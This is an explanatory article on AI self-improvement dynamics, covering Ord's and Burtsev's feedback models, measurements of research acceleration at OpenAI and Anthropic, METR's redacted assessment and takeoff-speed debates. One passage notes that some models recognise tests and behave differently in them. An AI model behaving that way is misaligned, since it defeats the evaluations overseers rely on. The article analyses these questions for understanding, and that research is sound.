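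METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, let agents spend money on speeding up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer models may do better. Even so, buying more AI labour is evidently not always equivalent to hiring more people, contrary to what the simple model assumes.

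### The time each generation takes

Training time could also slow the loop, because a frontier model may need months of training before it can contribute to its successor. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, the laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and still train a system with ten times the effective computing power. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

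Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the delay can also change the shape of the growth. In the economists' equation, any improvement immediately produces further improvement. This is why *r* above 1 leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. A real loop takes time to complete, called its generation time. If the generation time can't fall below, say, a week, the loop can run at most 52 times in a year. Each run adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite however quickly the additions grow.

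Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their total is finite. Generations of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, add up to 24 months even if there are infinitely many. Generations of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, following 12/*n*, also shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. Adding the same small amount each generation is enough for singular growth if the times shrink fast enough, but even enormous gains are not enough if they don't.

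Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, but growth could still be faster than exponential. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value, but it would never become infinite. An accelerating growth rate therefore does not by itself show that growth is singular, though even non-singular growth may be hard to keep up with.

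In a scenario Ord finds plausible, progress is at first exponential at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens each generation, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally slows as the system approaches some limit. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

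Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, and a system could exceed the threshold today and fall below it later. Ord therefore treats a measured *r* above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that companies report their generation times.

He also points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. The model could underestimate the effect, since AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. But even unlimited efficiency in tasks with clear scores might leave a system weak at work that is hard to score.

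Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the generation time with something close to Yudkowsky's *k*. His reproduction number is

*R*_AI = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from cycle to cycle if *R*_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

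Suppose *R*_AI is 1.2 and a development cycle takes six months. The effect of an improvement can then grow by at most 44 per cent a year, since 1.2² = 1.44. More researchers or chips can bring the laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher *R*_AI can raise it. When *R*_AI is just above 1, the effect grows so slowly that Burtsev expects the process to look like ordinary acceleration at first. A laboratory with enough money and chips can also progress rapidly while *R*_AI is still below 1.

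### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI development was to the threshold. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

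They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year, which implies that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Judging by how scores rise with computing power, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort per point.

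Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the earlier model's time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure was very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true return over this period was probably even lower.

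They therefore concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but were getting stronger. The 9 per cent return is an average, so the return could have risen recently. If the uplift had reached only 1.5 by the halfway point and then climbed to 4, the return would have been about 5 per cent per point in the first half and 13 per cent in the second.

The threshold is uncertain too. The assumed tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the main phase of training. A more recent estimate, which includes later improvements, is a tenfold gain each year. If research inputs still tripled, a tenfold gain would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the reported uplift would exceed it. With an uplift of 2, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the return would be about 4 per cent, still below the threshold. Research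 inputs may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If faster growth in inputs has not produced equally faster progress, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

The negative result is therefore reasonable for the period up to mid-2026, but too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining loop soon afterwards. It also leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue and the company spends it on chips and data. That feedback could push the whole process over the threshold even if software improvements alone did not.

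Passing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI improves some algorithms but not others, the others become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however good the system that rewrites it. Cunningham and colleagues also think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, than across a broad range of tasks.

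Finally, a calculation for one company could miss feedback that passes through others. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can exceed the threshold even if none does so alone. Suppose there are two similar laboratories, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.8 further units there and 0.3 at its rival, which learns from the published results or uses the improved model. Each laboratory's own loop would die out, but every unit leads to 1.1 further units across the pair.

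## What can be seen of the transition from inside and outside the laboratories

Neither laboratory in that example could tell from its own loop that the two together had passed the threshold. Even a single company's loop is hard to measure. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

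### From agent use to better models

A laboratory can measure AI's role in its research at several points between the effort that goes in and the models that come out.

| Indicator | What the laboratory counts | How it can rise without faster model progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use | The hours that agents run, or the cost of running them | Agents can spend hours on work that fails or that nobody needed |
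| Share of code | The proportion of new code that AI wrote | AI may write longer code, and a shortage of code may not be what holds research back |
| Task success | How often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them | The tasks may be minor, and people may spend the time they save on checking |
| Staff speed | How much more people get done with AI | People may misjudge their own speed, or finish sooner and then wait for chips |
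| Model progress | How fast the scores of new models rise | This is the progress itself, as far as the scores capture it |

The indicators near the top are the easiest to collect, but they can rise a long way while research speeds up only a little. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes one day of a ten-day experiment, even instant coding saves only a tenth of the time. Conversely, extra chips could speed up model progress at a laboratory whose staff had never used an agent.

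Inferring one indicator from another depends heavily on assumptions, as code output shows. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic, it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how far the resulting eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity. He assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before 2025, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presented this as his own opinion, which others at METR disagreed with, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

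The Cobb–Douglas formula, applied this time to code and the rest of a researcher's work, can illustrate the problem. The table shows how much total output increases when code output grows and the rest of the work stays the same.

| Weight of coding in the job | Eight times as much useful code | Four times as much, because half is padding |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
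| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Under this formula, output more than doubles only if coding is a large part of the job and the new code is nearly as good as the old. Neither condition is easy to establish by counting lines of code.

### OpenAI's two studies

The most detailed public figures on agent use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. At the start of the year, the company's median researcher by agent use made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and each researcher in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

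This doesn't mean agents did three-quarters of the research. An agent that runs for eight hours may do a week of a person's work or produce nothing usable. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had many more chips by then. A drop in requests for technical help is perhaps more persuasive. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they had not moved to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding its help sessions. A company can raise its token count by running more agents, but researchers with a broken experiment will presumably keep asking colleagues for help until something else solves the problem.

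OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Code dominated in January, but help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs grew noticeably afterwards. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction, and people still set the research priorities and chose which results to pursue.

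In the same study, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

The claim may well be true, but a system that meets the definition of an intern can still need a lot of supervision, because the definition concerns what the system can do, not how often it does so without help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the definition includes much longer tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

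A second study, by OpenAI in November 2026, found that agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Results varied widely between kinds of work.

The value of doubling an agent's success rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, a person does the task from the beginning.

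| How the team works | Hours of checking | Hours of redoing | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Agents succeed 23% of the time | 100 | 231 | 331 |
| Agents succeed 46% of the time | 100 | 162 | 262 |

In this example, agents go from wasting about a tenth of the team's time to saving about an eighth of it. The saving is small compared with the doubling, but the change from a loss to a gain could matter a great deal, because it becomes worthwhile to give agents far more work. If agents nearly always succeed at one kind of work and nearly always fail at another, researchers can also do much better than the average suggests by delegating the first kind and keeping the second.

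### Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that grades its AI research and development work by Claude's role in it. The headline figure is the share of work at level AL4, where Claude "leads" and people supervise. By this measure, Claude's share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

This measure is closer to what matters than a count of agent hours, because it concerns responsibility for the work. But Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Overstating Claude's role by the same amount throughout couldn't easily produce a rise from almost nothing to a quarter. But the rise could come from a shift in the models' standards, or from a change in the records they relied on as more of the work passed through Claude.

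A share can also rise because the total has grown. If people still led the same 100 projects and Claude led 35 more that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude's share would be 26 per cent even though it had replaced no one. Whether progress sped up would depend on how useful the 35 projects were.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Model progress is the last indicator in the sequence, and the hardest for outsiders to see. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on model progress from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The data covered training runs, the computing power they used, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff.

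The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing computing power. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

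The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

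METR's overall judgement is less certain than the interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The interval covers the statistical uncertainty about how fast the index rose. The wider range also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress, or that the comparison period was unusual.

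Both problems could make the acceleration look larger than it was. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and METR noted possible reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Suppose the index normally rises 12 points a year but rose only 10 a year in the comparison period. A later rise of 19 points a year would then be 1.9 times the measured rate but only about 1.6 times the normal rate.

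METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and a year-long average would dilute any such rise. The index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. METR found no highly significant contributions that AI had made fully autonomously, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

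METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that might stop progress over the following 12 months. It found no significant ones, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

### Findings of a smaller change

In September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is close to METR's result, since the estimate of 1.9 is slightly less than a doubling, its interval extends well below 2, and a recent rise can't yet be called sustained. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month reported a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included scores from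 newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, was more sceptical that September in an essay titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If models were making AI research much faster, we might expect them to be getting visibly better at such tasks. OpenAI's November figures weaken the argument, since unaided success on shorter tasks had doubled by October, but they don't refute it. Researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, so the success rate can rise partly because researchers learn what agents are good at, and it can then overstate how much the agents have improved.

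METR's report makes Naam's scepticism about Anthropic harder to maintain, but he wrote before it came out, and outsiders could not have seen the data behind it. The report also doesn't prove right those who expect an explosion. The pace has doubled once, but it could stay at its new level. Whether it keeps rising depends on the feedback condition, which METR didn't measure directly.

### Unreleased models and late results

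A few models account for much of the disagreement between outsiders and METR. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. None of them was public when METR's report appeared.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The newer models make this reading much harder to defend. A jump and a faster rate can look identical for a while. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one exceptional model adds 9 more, the year's total is 19 points, the same as if the rate had nearly doubled. The following year, the index would rise by 10 points if there had been a single jump and by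 19 if the rate had increased. Telling the two apart requires testing the newest models, which outsiders can't do.

Companies can also get more out of the same model than the public can, by using more computing power each time they run it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that they use thousands of times as much. An outside test of a released model would miss this advantage even if the laboratory had no better unreleased model. Direct testing is also limited because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

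Even a laboratory with full access to its own models learns about an acceleration late. Suppose its index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the rate suddenly doubles. Two months later, the newest model is 5 points better instead of 2.5. If a score can easily be wrong by 2 points, nobody can be sure that anything has changed. After six months the model is 7.5 points ahead of the old trend, but by then the laboratory is probably using the improved models to build others.

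Training adds to the delay. If a method discovered in March reaches a finished frontier model only in August, the model's August score partly reflects how fast research was going in the spring. Agent use and code output change sooner, but they are the indicators most weakly connected to progress.

### What people believe about their own speed

One way to avoid the delay is to ask researchers how much faster they are working now. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that figure with Claude Mythos 5.

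METR had good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they worked on and knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

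The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to the effect of AI in late 2026. The misjudgement is more likely to have lasted, because it concerns how people judge their own work. Waiting while an agent works may feel easier than writing code, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time.

METR's later data suggest a speed-up but don't establish its size. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both estimates probably understate the speed-up, because the experiment lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had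 held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so randomised trials will get harder to run as their results matter more.

Surveys inside a laboratory have additional weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also considered the October Slack polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is different from the company's.

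Even if the survey's figure of 12 were accurate, it wouldn't contradict METR's estimate that progress had only doubled. If labour has a weight of one third in research and computing power stays fixed, as in the Cobb–Douglas example in the previous section, 12 times the labour yields 2.3 times the output. But 5 times the labour yields 1.7 times the output, which fits METR's estimate about as well. The pace of progress therefore can't be used to check the survey, because even a large error in the survey would hardly change the pace it implies.

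### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Suppose progress has reached 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. If the causes add up, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and everything else contributed 0.18. Only AI's contribution could be part of a self-improvement loop. The rest could come from better researchers, a new method that happened to work well or more chips for experiments.

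Measuring AI's share directly would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. There is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare it with, and the company is unlikely to take Claude away from half of its teams for a year to find out. METR had to combine interviews, internal estimates and the timing of the acceleration, which is why it attached so much uncertainty to the 80 per cent figure.

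METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. So an observer who credited the whole early rise to AI would have been wrong at the time, but might have looked right a year later. Someone who correctly explained the early rise by other causes might also keep using that explanation after it had stopped being true.

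METR found that training compute did not start growing faster. It kept growing and contributing to progress, as it had before October 2025. Chips could therefore account for much of the index's fast rise, and only the change in its rate needs another explanation.

Pauses can be hard to interpret for a similar reason. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decrease. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. From the outside, a halt to work on one model can look like a halt to research even if most of the chips have moved to other experiments.

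### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

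The public evidence, mainly the growth of the index and the staff's own estimates, is therefore not a fair sample of what METR saw. The missing material might considerably strengthen the case for an acceleration. METR also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Without seeing it, readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

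Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report from Anthropic in the coming weeks.

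His argument is serious, because if a particular training method explains the acceleration, fully explaining the evidence would also show rivals how to reproduce it. But the argument applies less well to results than to methods. A graph of scores for unnamed models would show rivals that faster progress is possible without showing them how to achieve it, and Anthropic did allow METR to publish some results of this kind. The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome, so its judgement about what to publish needs some outside check.

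The difference between what Anthropic knew and what it published had already mattered in August. Its public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

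A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" would not picture an estimate of 1.97, even though 1.97 is less than 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They disagreed about how close the company was to the point where its own policy calls for more caution, and outsiders could not have known of the disagreement until METR read both versions.

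Confidential access could reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, because an inspector can check evidence without passing it to competitors. METR assessed Anthropic this way, but at the company's invitation, and the assessment covered no other developer. Elected bodies have had less success. The British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined, saying that disclosure could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne accepted that there was a case against publication and asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December.

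## Why forecasts of the transition disagree

Nobody knows which abilities a takeoff requires, so publishing the redacted evidence would not settle when self-improvement will take off. In the August 2001 email that set out his milestones, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought he knew how to build components that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but admitted he didn't know whether they were necessary. He therefore couldn't safely rule out a takeoff before he had built any particular component.

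### Predicting from what is missing

Many forecasters argue that AI can't take over research until it gains an ability it still lacks, such as good judgement about which experiments to run. This follows only if the work can't be done without that ability. A model with poor judgement that can run a thousand experiments may discover more than a good researcher who can run ten. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, most of the gain on SWE-bench appeared even when the agent making the edits never improved.

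In 2013 Yudkowsky made a similar point about Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but he thought the requirement was far stricter than necessary. Natural selection has no foresight and can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence. But this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, by the simple estimate he cited. So even when an ability isn't needed in principle, lacking it can cause a very long delay.

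If a list of sufficient components is right, a takeoff should follow soon after all the components work together. That gives a latest date but no earliest one, so two people can agree about everything current models can't do and still disagree by decades about when a takeoff will happen.

In late 2026, the missing capability that forecasters discuss most is "research taste", the ability to come up with good ideas and recognise them. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while AI worked mainly as an assistant, so a speed-up evidently didn't require models with better taste than people. It is still unknown whether a takeoff would require them.

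### Arguments for a sudden change

The last missing component could matter far more than the ones before it. By Amdahl's law, fully automating half of research would only double its pace, but automating 99 per cent instead of 90 would raise the speed-up from 10 times to 100. A laboratory could therefore automate its work steadily for years and get most of the acceleration at the end.

The change could also be sudden if feedback has a critical value. Fermi had calculated that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. The 57th layer was much like the others, but adding it raised the multiplication factor *k* above 1. In the scenario Yudkowsky considered more likely, one AI project crosses the equivalent threshold through a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has. The leader could then improve so much in seven days that a rival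 only seven days behind would have no hope of catching up.

He compared this with the evolution of humans and chimpanzees, in which human ancestors kept pulling ahead because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to chimpanzees. The comparison is weaker for AI development because laboratories reward research ability at every step, while natural selection never rewarded apes for doing science. Laboratories therefore have a better chance of producing and noticing the intermediate stages.

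### Arguments for a gradual change

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky, thinks progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy. In Yudkowsky's summary of this view, each agent contributes only a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI wouldn't change that. An AI that discovered an improvement would gain more by selling it to many other AIs than by keeping it, and AIs that fell behind could catch up cheaply, so no single system would get far ahead of the rest.

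Hanson expects the transition to be gradual but not slow. In 1998 he predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky accepted part of Hanson's argument about sharing, since chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, but he still expected one project to pull ahead.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different argument for a gradual change. He expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to arrive before AI that is good at it. Improving AI is one of many things people do, and there is no obvious reason for AI to master it long before everything else. Even within AI research, people will still be useful for some tasks after AI has taken over others, so the acceleration should build over years. By the time an excellent self-improver exists, mediocre ones will already have sped up research and made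 many of the easy improvements.

Christiano therefore doesn't treat *k* = 1 as the decisive threshold. He thinks *k* could exceed 1 well before a takeoff, while progress is still slow by human standards but accelerating. In 2022 he predicted that when AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median estimate of about a trillion. Checking this prediction would help test his view, and it may soon be possible if METR is right about Anthropic, although value is harder to measure than revenue.

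A gradual takeoff can still be frightening. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a model by Tom Davidson, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. In that model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People who expect gradual change may also expect it soon. Christiano, for example, said in November that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

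### How the arguments fare against the evidence

Christiano was right that mediocre self-improvers would come first. The Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents all fit that description. But Yudkowsky also expected a seed AI to start out weak and use up the improvements within its reach, so these systems aren't evidence for one side over the other. Both sides can explain several other observations just as easily.

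| Observation | If the transition is sudden | If the transition is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes improve quickly, then level off | *k* is still below 1, or a component is missing | The base model is fixed, and progress resumes with the next one |
| Most individual improvements are modest | The decisive improvement hasn't arrived | Progress is always the sum of such improvements |
| Anthropic's progress sped up while people still led most of the work | Much larger gains will come when people are no longer needed | AI's contribution grows as it takes over more tasks |

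The growth rate of Anthropic's scores bends sharply around October 2025. This does not by itself show a sudden change, because a one-off boost followed by a growing contribution from AI could produce the same bend without any threshold in the feedback. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, suggests that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have triggered such a boost.

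The evidence on Hanson's premises is mixed. The prototypes made many small, practical improvements, such as better file viewers and shorter requests. The leading systems of 2026 are mostly large neural networks trained in similar ways, and some scaffold improvements transfer between models from different companies. Yudkowsky had argued that projects would find it hard to share improvements, partly because of the variety of AI designs.

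AI companies keep some of their most valuable methods secret. In defending its redactions, Anthropic assumes that rivals don't already know what caused its acceleration. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI research published in November found only a small increase in the rate at which OpenAI's models improve, on a measure similar to the one METR used for Anthropic. If good ideas spread quickly between companies, we would expect their progress to speed up at about the same time. The difference might instead come from how each company measured progress, or from OpenAI's restrictions on its own experiments.

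If one laboratory pulled far ahead because of a single secret discovery, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Several years of moderate acceleration at many companies would favour the views of Hanson and Christiano, but anyone who expects a jump at the very end could still say it hadn't happened yet.

### Cotra's calculation

The day after METR published its report, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubled pace would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and had neither worked on the report nor seen the unredacted version. Her argument has five steps, each with its own assumption:

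1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress. This assumes that METR's estimate is right and that nearly all of the acceleration comes from AI.
2. Software must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. This assumes that overall progress is the product of training compute and software efficiency, and that compute has kept growing at its old rate.
3. Researchers would have needed a labour uplift of 4 to 9 to reach this pace. This assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally under the Cobb–Douglas rule, so the uplift is the square of the software speed-up.
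4. The uplift today may be about 10. This assumes that several months of faster progress have already used up easy ideas, so researchers need more help to keep going at the same pace.
5. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each gain in ability raises the uplift by more than the remaining ideas get harder.

The second step is to calculate how much faster software progress must be for total progress to double. Cotra calls software innovations "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as training with more chips. Suppose these innovations and growth in compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Software must then contribute three units to double the total from two to four, if compute still contributes one. If compute used to contribute only half as much as software, software progress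 would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's best guess is about 2.5 to 3, and she lowers the bottom of the range to 2 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. The table assumes that software and compute contributed equally in the past. The labour columns give the uplift after step 3, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

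| Overall speed-up from AI | Software speed-up | Labour uplift if labour has a weight of 1/2 | Labour uplift if labour has a weight of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of METR's range for the overall speed-up, on the assumption that AI caused all of it. The second row is closest to METR's central estimate of the part AI caused.

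If computing power is harder to replace than Cobb–Douglas implies, step 3 may not work. Under the alternative formula used earlier, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so no uplift could make software improve three times as fast. METR's finding could then be true only if AI had also helped in other ways, for example by designing experiments that need less computing power.

Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, which raises a similar question about how freely one kind of work can replace another. Kwa notes that if researchers needed code and their other work in fixed proportions, we wouldn't expect code output to more than double, unless perhaps some of the code was wasted. So either researchers can benefit somewhat from extra code without doing more of everything else, or much of the new code adds little.

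For step 4, suppose that the labour needed to keep research at its old pace doubles each year, and that hiring meets this need. At twice the pace, the labour needed quadruples each year. Hiring still provides only one of the two doublings, so the uplift from AI has to double every year to maintain the new pace. An initial uplift of 4 to 9 would have to reach about 6 to 13 after six months, a range that includes Cotra's estimate of 10.

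Cotra notes that her estimate fits surprisingly well with the answers in Anthropic's staff polls. This fit is weak evidence, because reasonable changes to the assumptions would have made the estimate fit an answer of 5 or 25 just as well.

The final extrapolation is the least certain part. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old pace, the company will make as much progress in the next year as it used to make in two. If its pace instead doubles every six months, it will make as much as it used to make in about 4.3 years, and in the year after that, as much as in 17. After three months, though, the two cases would differ by only a tenth of a year's progress at the old pace. On an index that used to rise 15 points a year, that is about 1.5 points, which is too little to detect reliably.

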